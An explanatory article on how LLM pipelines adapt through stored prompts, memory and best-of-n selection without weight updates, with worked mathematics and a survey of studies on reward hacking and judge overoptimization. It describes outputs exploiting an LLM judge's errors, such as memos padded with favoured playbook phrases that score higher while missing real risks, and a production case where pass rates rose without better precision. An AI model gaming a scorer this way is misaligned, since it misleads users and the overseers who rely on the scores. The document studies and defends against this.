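# How LLM Pipelines Adapt Without Weight Updates: Selection, Stored Prompts and Memory

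## The parts of a pipeline and what can change in them

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Companies usually combine it with ordinary software that writes the model's instructions, runs it several times, compares the results and keeps files from one day to the next. The model and this software together form a pipeline. The pipeline's behaviour can change while the model stays the same for months, and understanding how requires knowing which parts stay fixed.

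The model's weights do not change while the pipeline runs. They are the numerical parameters, billions of them in a large model, that turn an input into an output. The developer sets them during training by running the model on enormous amounts of text and adjusting them slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. Once training ends, the weights are a fixed file. A law firm that rents access to a model usually cannot edit that file, and nothing the firm sends to the model changes it.

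A call is one run of the model on one input. During a call, the model computes a probability for every token (a fragment of text, roughly four characters of English) that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Every step uses the model's weights without changing them. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) writes the model as a function, f(p) → a, from a prompt p to an answer a. It calls the model memory-less because no parameter changes during a call and no variable holds a history afterwards. A second call can build on the first only if the first call's text is included in the second call's prompt.

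When a user types a follow-up question in a chat product, the model seems to remember the first question because the application resends the whole conversation. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes the same process in coding assistants, where the client program sends the standing instructions, tool definitions and complete message history on every call, including the parts that have not changed. OpenAI tells developers that each text generation request is "independent and stateless". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* likewise describes the interface to its Claude models as stateless by default, and adds that the earlier replies a developer sends back don't have to come from Claude. The developer can make them up, and the model will continue from them because it has no other record of the conversation.

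A small exception is a beta feature that lets Anthropic store a conversation on its own servers, so the developer sends only the new messages. The stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request. Even then, the conversation is kept outside the weights and reaches the model as input.

### Weights θ and stored state c

If a call has nothing to work with except the weights, the text and the settings under which it runs, then any lasting difference between Monday's behaviour and Friday's on the same contract must come from one of those. A notation from Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, keeps them apart. Lightly repunctuated, it is

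π(y | x; θ, c)

which stands for the probability that the model produces output y from input x, given weights θ and stored state c. Stored state is anything outside the weights that survives a call and can affect a later one. It has to meet both conditions. A draft that the program deletes does not survive. A log file that no later call ever uses survives perfectly well and still isn't stored state, because it cannot affect anything.

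Other papers call c the context or the harness, and define it broadly. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines the harness as all code and configuration other than the model itself, including inference parameters such as temperature. So c includes numerical settings as well as prompt text.

Editing the temperature, a single number in a file, changes what the model tends to write (π) but leaves the weights (θ) the same. At each step the model computes a raw score z for every candidate token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If only two tokens are possible, with raw scores 1 and 0, the first has a probability of about 73% at T = 1 and about 88% at T = 0.5.

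The word "tends" is needed because the software draws tokens at random, so two calls with identical x, θ and c can return different answers. The system has changed when the probabilities of its answers have changed, and a different answer on Friday doesn't prove that they have.

Chen and colleagues index the stored state by time step and write its update as c_{t+1} = f(c_t, H_t). Here H_t is the record of inputs, outputs and rewards up to step t, and f is whatever procedure edits the stored state using that record. θ has no index because it stays fixed.

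### A contract-review pipeline

Suppose a company has built a pipeline for contract review, which means finding the clauses in an agreement that carry particular risks. *ContractEval* (2025) tests language models on this task across 41 categories of legal risk.

A contract x arrives. The program makes n drafting calls, say eight, with the same instructions, and gets back eight different review memos because of the random draws. It then makes eight judge calls, one for each memo. In each call, a language model, possibly the same one, receives the contract, the memo and a written rubric, and returns a score from 0 to 10. The program sends the top-scoring memo to the lawyer who asked for it and deletes the other seven. This method is called best-of-n. Each of the sixteen calls has access to the others only through what the program passes along.

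In the evening the program shuts down. Four things are still on the disk the next morning.

| Kept overnight | What it holds | Who can write to it | Which later calls read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings file | n, the temperature, the model version | An engineer, or a script that tries out values and compares scores | Every drafting and judge call runs under it, though its text enters no prompt |
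| Task prompt | Instructions for reviewing a contract | The legal team, or an optimizer (a program that rewrites the prompt from feedback) | Every drafting call, on every contract |
| Judge prompt | The rubric for scoring a memo | The legal team, or a separate program that compares the judge's scores with lawyers' scores | Every judge call, and no drafting call |
| Store of notes | Short lessons from earlier reviews | A model call at the end of each review, or a lawyer | Only those drafting calls for which a search step picks out the note |

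The company is invented, but the four stores all have counterparts in working systems. The task prompt and the notes, for example, both supply text to a drafting call. Chen and colleagues tested GEPA, which rewrites one strategy section shared by every task, so that an edit affects everything the system does afterwards. They also tested ReasoningBank, which stores a memory item after each episode and inserts only the most similar item into a later one. A bad sentence in the shared prompt therefore affects every contract, while a bad note may go unused for weeks and then spoil one review.

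The writer and the reader of a stored text can differ in other ways too. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts every session by loading instruction files from the project and the user's configuration, along with notes it wrote in earlier sessions. Only the notes come from the model's own earlier output. *Memorix* (2026) adds that a rule file in a subfolder takes effect only when the agent opens files in that folder.

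The judge prompt is a separate case because it is part of the measuring instrument. *TenetBench* (2026), which tests models against professional codes of ethics, defines a judge as a model, a prompt template and a list of output fields. By that definition, editing the rubric creates a new judge even if the underlying model stays the same. *TenetBench* froze its judge prompt before collecting any human labels, accepting that any error in the prompt would remain until the end of the study. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), on AI-written clinical notes, reports an experiment in which the judge prompt could change. A second model received descriptions of the judge's errors and proposed a new prompt, which the program kept if it scored better.

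*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes the real system closest to the whole pipeline. It is a field report on months of running prompt-optimization loops in production, and nine of its ten test suites concern legal and commercial documents. One coordinating agent holds all the tools and files. The helper calls that diagnose failures, draft changes to the prompt and review them start fresh on each iteration, and none of them can apply a change. Anything the system gains from one iteration to the next is therefore stored in the prompt under revision and a scorecard, both of which a person can read.

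The program code and θ could also change in the invented pipeline, but both stay fixed here for simplicity. The code includes the rule that the highest score wins. Some systems let a model edit such code, including Meta-Harness, the third method in the study by Chen and colleagues. θ would change if the provider replaced the model under the same product name without announcing it. Any before-and-after comparison would then mix the effect of the new model with the effect being measured, so the settings file names an exact version. *SkillBuffBench* likewise compares harnesses only at a fixed model.

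### Proxy score, task quality and reward hacking

The company wants memos that find the clauses that could hurt its client and explain them correctly. We call how well a memo does this its task quality, R(x, y). The program has the judge's score instead, which we call the proxy score, R̂(x, y), and it optimizes only that score.

Nobody can observe the true reward, R, directly. In a second paper on the subject, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) calls true reward an idealization and asks researchers to state what their independent evidence measures. For the pipeline, that evidence might come from a senior lawyer who rereads a sample of the returned memos without knowing their scores. This evidence is better than the judge's scores, but it can still be wrong. In the production systems described in the field report, Wahi found that a faulty import step had flipped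 some human reviewers' decisions, so contracts with real violations were labeled "compliant".

The judge itself can make crude errors. In the same field report, one clause contained a stray semicolon and an illegal initial term of thirty-six months with automatic renewal. The system under test flagged the term, but the judge failed it for not flagging the semicolon. A human expert who looked at the verdict had no doubt that the judge had reversed the importance of the two.

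Not every error of this kind matters to a pipeline that only ranks drafts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* is a useful case. For *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, mark legal exam papers that language models had written, with the correct legal analysis supplied. Its marks were uniformly higher than those of the human examining committee. Generosity alone would do no harm here: if the judge adds two points to every memo, the same memo comes out on top. But the model's feedback also missed many of the legal weaknesses that the committee had listed, and that is more worrying, because a memo with a hidden weakness can then overtake a sound one. (The judge is an old one by now, and one exam is a narrow base. The production cases in Wahi's field report come from models released in 2026.)

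Reward hacking is raising the proxy score by exploiting the scorer's errors, while task quality stagnates or falls. Suppose the company's rubric requires explanations in the terms of its contract playbook, and the judge gives high marks to almost any memo full of playbook phrases. A draft that identifies the thirty-six-month lock-in in plain words gets a 6, while one that misses the lock-in but repeats the stock phrases throughout gets a 9. The program returns the second draft because it scored higher, even though it is less useful to the lawyer.

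Wahi reports a similar case in production. A revised task prompt led the system to phrase every explanation in the judge's favoured vocabulary. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

Definitions of reward hacking differ on whether quality has to drop. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy's expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Across all stochastic policies (every way of assigning probabilities to actions), this holds only if the proxy or the true reward is constant. The result shows that a bad policy exists in all other cases, but a pipeline with eight drafts may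 never find it. In Wahi's vocabulary case, quality did not improve but did not fall either, so the case meets the wider definition used here but not a strict reading of the formal one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, links all these cases to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

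The judge prompt is also part of c, so revising it changes R̂. If the average score climbs from 6 to 8 over a week, the memos may have changed, or only the judge prompt may have.

The memo full of stock phrases could have won in two ways. In the first, one draft out of eight happened to use the phrases, the judge gave it a 9, and the program deleted the rest. Every file on disk stayed the same. In the second, such drafts had scored well during optimization, so the optimizer had added a line to the task prompt asking for playbook vocabulary. All eight drafts then used it on every contract, including contracts that played no part in the optimization. θ is the same in both cases. If θ never changes, in what sense can the system change, and does exploiting the scorer require such a change?

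In *Optimizing the Score*, Wahi answers no to the second part, because a single best-of-n call can exploit a scorer without any persistent learning. On the first part, Wahi argues that the absence of weight updates does not rule out system-level adaptation, in which earlier feedback, carried in stored state, changes the system's behaviour on the same input. Wahi argues for this from definitions, published cases and an exact calculation over five possible outputs, and ran no new experiments on language models.

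## How best-of-n exploits a scorer without learning

Suppose one in 200 of a model's draft memos misses the real risk in a contract but contains so many playbook phrases that the judge scores it above anything else the model writes. A lawyer who asks for a single memo gets such a draft 0.5% of the time, but with the same model, prompts and judge, a lawyer whose program generates 100 drafts and keeps the top-scoring one gets such a draft 39% of the time.

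The n draws in best-of-n are independent of one another, and if several outputs tie for the top score, the program picks one of them at random. If a single draw produces the exploit with probability p, then n draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one of them hits it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 0.005, this probability is 3.9% at n = 8, 39.4% at n = 100 and 99.3% at n = 1,000. The program returns the exploit whenever it appears among the drafts, because it outscores everything else. Nobody has to know about the judge's weakness or search for it, since random sampling can produce the bad draft by chance.

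An exploit does less damage when it only ties with good drafts. On a whole-number scale from 0 to 10, several of eight memos will often share the top score. If four memos tie, one of them is bad, and the pipeline picks among them at random, the lawyer gets the bad memo a quarter of the time.

### The winner's curse

Selection favours overestimates even when the scorer doesn't systematically overrate stock phrases. In auctions, economists call this effect the winner's curse. Several companies estimate the value of an oil field, and the highest bidder wins. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest one is probably too high, so the winner overpays. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to best-of-n, arguing that the more candidates there are, the more likely it is that the winner was chosen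 because its score was too high.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of the overestimate for a simple case. Let the proxy score be the true quality R plus an independent error Z, both following a bell curve. The expected quality of an output with score s is then

E[R | R̂ = s] = E[R] + (s − E[R̂]) · Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(Z))

Suppose memos have an average quality of 5, and both their quality and the judge's error have a variance of 1. Quality then accounts for half the variance in scores, so a memo that scores 8 has an expected quality of only 6.5. The highest-scoring of eight memos scores about 7.0 on average, but its quality averages about 6.0. The judge therefore overrates the winner by about one point on average, even though its errors across all memos average zero.

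The lawyer is still better off with a 6.0 than with the 5.0 that a single draft would average, and a larger n would help further. Errors of this kind make selection less effective but never make the result worse. Quality falls as n grows only if the errors are concentrated among the drafts the scorer ranks highest.

### Five possible outputs

Wahi constructs a case small enough to calculate exactly. The model can produce only five outputs. The scorer, which Wahi calls proxy A, is roughly right about the three common ones and badly wrong about the two rare ones.

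| Output | Probability in one draw | Task quality R | Proxy score R̂ | Cumulative probability F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.800 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.960 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.995 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.000 |

The last column holds the probability that one draw scores no higher than the output in that row. All n draws score no higher than output i with probability F_i^n. The best of them is exactly i if all n score no higher than i but not all of them fall below it, so best-of-n returns i with probability

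q_n(i) = F_i^n − F_{i−1}^n

For output c at n = 8, the probability of being selected is 0.96^8 − 0.80^8 = 0.7214 − 0.1678, or about 0.554. The averages below weight each output's quality and score by its probability of being selected.

| n | Share of c | Share of d | Share of e | Task quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.035 | 0.005 | 0.309 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.282 | 0.068 | 0.010 | 0.477 | 0.474 |
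| 8 | 0.554 | 0.239 | 0.039 | 0.680 | 0.776 |
| 32 | 0.270 | 0.581 | 0.148 | 0.491 | 0.899 |
| 100 | 0.017 | 0.589 | 0.394 | 0.290 | 0.950 |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.102 | 0.999 |

Up to n = 8, selection mostly replaces the poor outputs a and b with c, the best output. After that, d and e increasingly replace c. At n = 100, the average quality is lower than that of a single unselected draw, while the proxy score has more than tripled. Anyone who sees only the last column will conclude that a hundred drafts are better than eight. The scorer would rate a best-of-100 output higher than a fresh draw about 98% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

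The formula depends only on the model's output probabilities, the scorer's ranking and n, none of which changes from one task to the next. In the notation of stored state, c_{t+1} = c_t. Wiping the disk between tasks would not change any number in the table. If a thousand identical tasks arrive at n = 100, the pipeline returns e with probability 0.394 on every one. It returns e about 394 times in total, but the high scores it receives do not make e more likely on later tasks.

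The six rows of the table therefore describe six different pipelines rather than one pipeline at six points in time. If an engineer sees the scores rise and changes n from 8 to 100 in the settings file, the new setting persists, but it comes from the engineer's tuning, not from best-of-n.

### How far selection moves the output

Researchers usually measure how far a selection rule has moved a system from its original model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For original probabilities p and selected probabilities q, it is

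D(q ‖ p) = Σ_i q(i) ln(q(i) / p(i))

The logarithm measures how much more probable selection makes an output, and the sum averages these logarithms over the outputs the pipeline returns. If selection changes nothing, the sum is zero. In Wahi's example at n = 8, selection makes output c about 3.5 times as probable as in a single draw and output e about 7.9 times as probable, and the sum is 1.11. At n = 100, the sum is 3.35.

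For best-of-n there is a ceiling that needs no knowledge of the model or the scorer:

D ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The expression comes from replacing each draft with its quantile u, the share of all drafts it outscores. In a single draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest u among n draws has density n·u^(n−1), and the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) under that density is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The ceiling is 1.20 at n = 8 and 3.62 at n = 100, a little above the exact values in the example.

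Papers on best-of-n long treated this expression as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula overstates the divergence when the model is likely to draw the same output twice. For long texts, where repeats are rare, it is close to exact as long as n isn't enormous.

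The divergence limits how much damage selection can do, but only loosely. Wahi shows that if the scorer's error R̂ − R always lies within a range of width w, selection can change the average error by at most w·√(D/2). In the five-output example, w is 1, so the bound at n = 8 is 0.745, while the actual change is about 0.105. For the same divergence, the bound is also the same whether selection moves towards c or e, so a pipeline can stay close to its original model and still go wrong.

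### Does quality have to fall?

Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking for any selection method with a parameter, such as n, that raises both the expected proxy score and the KL divergence as it increases. Hacking occurs if there is a value above which expected true quality is always lower than at that value. They call the largest such value the hacking threshold, which is n = 8 in Wahi's example. This definition requires expected true quality to fall, so it is narrower than the one used for the contract pipeline.

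Khalaf and colleagues' main theorem covers methods, including best-of-n, that shift probability steadily towards higher proxy scores, in a precisely defined sense, as a tuning parameter increases. They claim that, for any bounded measure of true quality, expected quality either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. They predict which pattern will occur from how true quality changes with the proxy score at the top and bottom of the scorer's ranking.

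| Regime | Quality as n grows | At the bottom of the ranking, a higher score means | At the top, a higher score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises throughout | Better outputs | Better outputs |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls | Better outputs | Worse outputs |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises | Worse outputs | Better outputs |
| Immediate decline | Falls throughout | Worse outputs | Worse outputs |

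One row of the table is monotonic improvement, so the table doesn't support the theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", or the paper's abstract, which calls the rise and fall "an inevitable property of a broad class of inference-time mechanisms". Some imperfect scorers do no damage, such as the judge that adds two points to every memo. If R̂ = R + 0.2 for each of Wahi's five outputs, average quality rises from 0.309 at n = 1 to 0.798 at n = 8 and 0.900 at n = 100, which is as good as the model can do. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so any error that preserves the order is harmless at every n, and whether quality falls depends on which outputs the scorer overrates.

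Even the weaker claim, that quality changes direction at most once as n grows, is too broad. Suppose the average quality of outputs at quantile u of the scorer's ranking is u − 1.85u² + u³. Best-of-n then has an expected quality of n/(n+1) − 1.85n/(n+2) + n/(n+3). This is 0.133 at n = 1, rises to 0.142 at n = 2, falls to 0.136 at n = 7 and then climbs towards 0.150. Expected quality changes direction twice, even though average quality rises with the score at both ends of the ranking, which, by the table, should mean steady improvement. The error is in the proof, which applies a theorem about a fixed function to a function that changes with n. This matters in practice because HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' procedure for tuning n, assumes a single peak.

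*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a safer version of the result. As n grows, the quality of best-of-n cannot change direction more often than the curve of average true quality against the scorer's ranking. In Wahi's example, that curve rises from a to c and then falls, and best-of-n quality likewise rises once and falls once. The cubic changes direction twice, so best-of-n quality can do so at most twice.

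Gui and colleagues also ask which kinds of scorer error make quality fall at the highest scores. They assume that quality has a maximum and that the scorer adds an error independent of quality. An extremely high score can then come from an excellent output with a moderate error or an ordinary output with a huge one. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If errors follow a normal distribution, huge ones are so rare that the excellent output is more likely, and quality keeps improving with n. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails, quality levels off. If they follow Student's t distribution, whose tails are fatter still, extreme scores eventually carry no information about quality, and quality falls back to that of a random draw.

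Their simulations are consistent with this. Of 54 main settings with up to 512 draws, quality fell in 24, kept rising in 20, and levelled off or gave an unclear result in the other 10. It matters a great deal whether the scorer's errors are independent of output quality. If the scorer is most erratic on the worst outputs, even normally distributed errors can make best-of-n worse than choosing at random, as happened in one simulated setting.

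### Measurements on reward models

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of the rise and fall, using GPT-3 models that are now several generations old. Their scorers were reward models, neural networks that learn from pairwise comparisons which outputs people prefer and then score each output with a single number. Because human comparisons are expensive, the researchers used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters to label pairs of outputs instead. They then trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. Best-of-n selected outputs by the proxy's score, and the researchers treated the gold model's score as true quality.

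They expressed the result in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy model. The first term is the early gain from selection and the second is the growing loss. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β), and is back to the level of an unselected draw at d = α/β. Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, so the decline was gentler.

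The formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested with up to 60,000 draws per prompt, so it is a prediction and not only a fit. The test extends the range of d only from about 2.4 to about 3.2, despite using sixty times as many draws, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n.

Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to outputs unlike the proxy model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the model may learn to reward length, and heavy selection then picks answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. A winner's curse from normally distributed errors would only have slowed the gain. The gold model is a weak point of the design because it shares an architecture with the proxies and may make the same mistakes, which the experiment cannot detect.

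The amount of training data also mattered: below about 2,000 comparisons the proxy models were scarcely better than chance. But Gao and colleagues found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons behind the scorer, the gain in true quality grows roughly as

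√min(log M, K)

In their simplified model, each possible response's quality is drawn from a bell curve, and the comparisons cover only some of the responses. More search helps until K reaches about log M. After that, the selection rule has used all the information about quality in the comparisons, and further search risks favoring responses that the scorer overrates. It is therefore worth drawing more drafts when the scorer is trained on more data. They tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons, and report that it explains 97% to 99% of the variation. The law doesn't carry over directly to the contract pipeline, because the judge there works from a written rubric and has no M.

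### Capping the number of draws

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer outputs, but it is hard to tell how many to draw because the usual benchmarks for reward models average over all kinds of output. At n = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of the scorer's ranking nearly half the time. A defect confined to that 1% can therefore spoil the pipeline's results while barely changing the benchmark score.

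Gui and colleagues therefore compare the true quality of the highest-ranked outputs with the average for the same prompt, and cap n if the top outputs are worse. They tried this with 13 reward models on five kinds of task, using a public collection from 2024 that has 32 answers per prompt, each with known correctness. In six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top eighth of the ranking was worse than average. All six involved MBPP+, a benchmark of short programming problems.

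With Eurus-RM-7B as the scorer, the share of correct programs peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at n = 32. Three other reward models lowered the share from the second draw onwards. By n = 32, it had fallen 17.1 points with one of them, InternLM2-7B, and 7.6 points with Nemotron-340B, by far the largest of the group.

To test the cap fairly, Gui and colleagues chose it on half of the prompts and measured its effect on the other half. Compared with always drawing 32 outputs, the cap gained 0.85 percentage points on average over all 65 combinations and 9.2 points in the six bad ones. The check needs outputs whose correctness is known, which are easy to get for programs with test cases but hard to get for contract memos. It also did not clearly beat ordinary rank accuracy at predicting where a cap would help. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the check scored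 0.983 and rank accuracy scored 0.972, a difference within the margin of error.

A clean result at one n also gives no evidence about larger n. A defect in the top fraction δ of the ranking hardly shows until n approaches 1/δ. Output e in Wahi's example has a δ of 0.005, so a test with 32 draws would show the harm from d but little of the harm from e.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the failure can depend on how the scorer receives its input. The reward model Tulu-3 8B scored a fixed set of 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems. Accuracy showed no reliable decline when the model received both the question and the answer, but when it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6.0 points by n = 256. There was also no reliable decline when the researchers masked the question but kept the conversation format, so Gui and colleagues conclude that the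 changed format, rather than the missing question, may be to blame.

### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n also draws n outputs, but it returns output i with probability proportional to exp(λR̂_i) instead of always returning the highest-scoring one. At λ = 0 it picks uniformly at random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. With a moderate λ, it fairly often returns a draft that scores 0.80 over one that scores 0.92, so a slight lead in the score matters less.

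Khalaf and colleagues first tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a scorer that was accurate except near the top, where they made higher scores mean lower quality. Even when only the top 5% of responses had wrong scores, the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached roughly 50. They then trained small reward models on preferences from a stronger one, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs, and used them to select among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. A well-chosen λ reached the peak quality and avoided the decline. When the scores conflicted with true quality throughout, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the scorer.

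With very many draws, soft best-of-n approaches a distribution in which each output's original probability is multiplied by exp(λR̂). Wahi also calculates this distribution for the five outputs. Task quality peaks at about 0.666, with λ near 6, and falls to 0.398 by λ = 20. Unlimited draws therefore do no harm if λ is right, but the result is no better than ordinary best-of-n at n = 8, which reaches 0.680. To find the right λ, Khalaf and colleagues need a sample of outputs with known true quality. In tests by Gui and colleagues, a rank-based version of soft selection gained 9.2 points on the six bad combinations, the same as the cap.

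### Pessimistic selection

A pessimistic rule lowers the score of any output about which the scorer is likely to be wrong. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this without labelled outcomes. They train a small second network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses. On responses like those it trained on, the predictor does well. On unusual ones it makes larger errors, and the method, which they call caution, subtracts that error from the score:

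adjusted score = R̂(x, y) − λ · (prediction error on x, y)

The predictor trains once, before deployment, and then stays fixed, so this pipeline doesn't learn from its tasks either.

They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer school maths problems (GSM8K), harder maths problems (MATH-500) and a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). They sampled up to 512 responses per question. The predictor was trained only on responses to GSM8K problems. Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512, in percent.

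| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

Yu and colleagues report a 15.5% improvement on GSM8K, but that number compares their method's peak accuracy with the final accuracy of plain best-of-n. When both use n = 512, their method raises accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%, which is still a large gain. They also say that accuracy rises steadily with n, though their own figures show a small drop after the peak.

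On the two harder benchmarks, the reward model had become so unreliable that using the penalty alone, which selects the most familiar-looking response, worked better than combining the two. On BigBench-Hard, adding the penalty to the reward model slowed the collapse, but accuracy at n = 512 was still well below its peak.

An earlier pessimistic method, by Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), limits how far the whole distribution of selected outputs can move from the original model's. Yu and colleagues report that it prevents the decline but seldom beats ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n, because it restricts good unusual outputs along with bad ones. Their own method works when exploits look strange, as in one of their examples, where a long-winded wrong answer ignored the required format, but it can miss exploits that look ordinary. If a contract memo is full of stock playbook phrases,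 for example, the predictor may have no basis for lowering its score.

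## Telling selection, refinement and adaptation apart

Suppose the contract company finds that 10% of Monday's memos and 20% of Friday's are padded with playbook phrases. Best-of-n alone cannot explain the rise, because it would produce padded memos at the same rate on the same contracts. The optimizer may have added a line to the task prompt after padded memos scored well. But a colleague may have edited the notes for an unrelated reason, Friday's contracts may have been different, or the provider may have replaced the model. Only the optimizer's edit would count as system-level adaptation.

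### Four conditions

In the update rule c_{t+1} = f(c_t, H_t), best-of-n is the case where f ignores the record H_t and returns c_t unchanged. Even when f does change the state, it may ignore the scores, or use them to write something that never affects an output. A system adapts only if all of these hold:

1. Some state survives the call.
2. Its content depends on earlier feedback, so that different scores would have led f to write something else.
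3. Altering that state, and nothing else, alters the output probabilities on a fixed test input.
4. The alteration tracks the feedback: outputs like those that scored well become more likely, and outputs like those that scored badly become less likely.

A real system shows why the third condition is needed. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) describes AIDE², a program that rewrites the code of an AI research agent and keeps a rewrite only if the agent's grade improves. The final agent contained a rule that penalized candidates with suspiciously high scores, to avoid choosing one that had scored well by luck. The rule had survived selection based on grades, but when the researchers replayed it over later runs, they found that it had never changed which candidate the agent chose.

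The fourth condition separates adaptation from drift, which is a change in behaviour that the feedback did not steer. For example, a program might append every judge score to the task prompt. After a thousand reviews, the prompt ends in a column of numbers that crowds out the instructions, and the memos get shorter as a result. The state depends on the feedback and changes the outputs, but any other thousand scores would have shortened the memos just as much.

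None of the conditions requires improvement. A prompt that tracks a bad judge's scores has adapted, even if the memos are worse for it.

### Erase, copy, shuffle

In the erase test, the company restores Monday's stored state, changes nothing else and runs the same test contracts again. If the share of padded memos falls from 20% back to 10%, the stored state was responsible for the increase. Because outputs are random, the company needs about 200 calls under each state for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 20%.

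The copy test installs Friday's state on a fresh instance, which has the same model and code but has not run before. If 20% of the new instance's first memos are padded, the copied files are enough to produce the behaviour. If not, the behaviour depends on something that wasn't copied, such as a conversation on the provider's server or a file that nobody listed.

A randomly edited prompt could pass both tests. To rule out drift, the company has to rerun the whole week from Monday's state with the scores randomly reassigned among the memos. This shuffle test keeps the same set of scores and removes only the link between each memo and its score. If padding still rises to 20%, the scores weren't driving it. The company needs several real and several shuffled runs, because the optimizer's edits also vary by chance. It should shuffle only the scores that f receives. If best-of-n uses shuffled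 scores too, the test also breaks the selection step, and nobody can tell which change mattered.

Few researchers run anything like the shuffle test. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test. In its optimizer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared its answers with the correct ones, criticized its own prompt and rewrote it. The questions came from three sets: expert-level science, puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operators. In some runs, the researchers replaced the correct answers with wrong ones. The resulting prompts did not do significantly worse on any set.

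With 30 runs per setup, the comparison had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect and could easily have missed a small one. Some versions also tested each new prompt on separate validation questions before accepting it. These versions had only five runs per setup and a 12% chance of detecting even a large effect, so their null result is very weak evidence that there was no effect.

Asking the model to improve the prompt, without giving it any data, raised accuracy on the science and arithmetic questions. But on the puzzles, leaving out the answers hurt performance in the 30-run setups. Melcer and colleagues think the optimizer mostly produced general advice about format and approach, such as reasoning step by step, which can help even if the answers used in optimization are wrong. If so, the prompts improved and stayed improved, but much of the gain did not depend on the feedback. A higher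 score after optimization is weak evidence of adaptation unless the experiment includes a control that removes or corrupts the feedback.

### Five hard cases

| Case | Does state survive? | Does it depend on feedback? | Does it change outputs? | Does the change track feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n with a log nobody reads | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cache of old answers | Yes | Only if scores decide what it keeps | Yes, on repeated inputs | Only if scores decide what it keeps |
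| Store filled with random notes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Provider silently replaces the model | Yes, unchanged | No | The new weights do | No |
| Agent that reads its own old web posts | Yes, on the web | If it learns how readers reacted | Yes | If readers' reactions steer it |

The log contains every score, but deleting it changes no output. If an engineer reads the log and raises n, the log does affect later calls, and the pipeline and engineer together have adapted.

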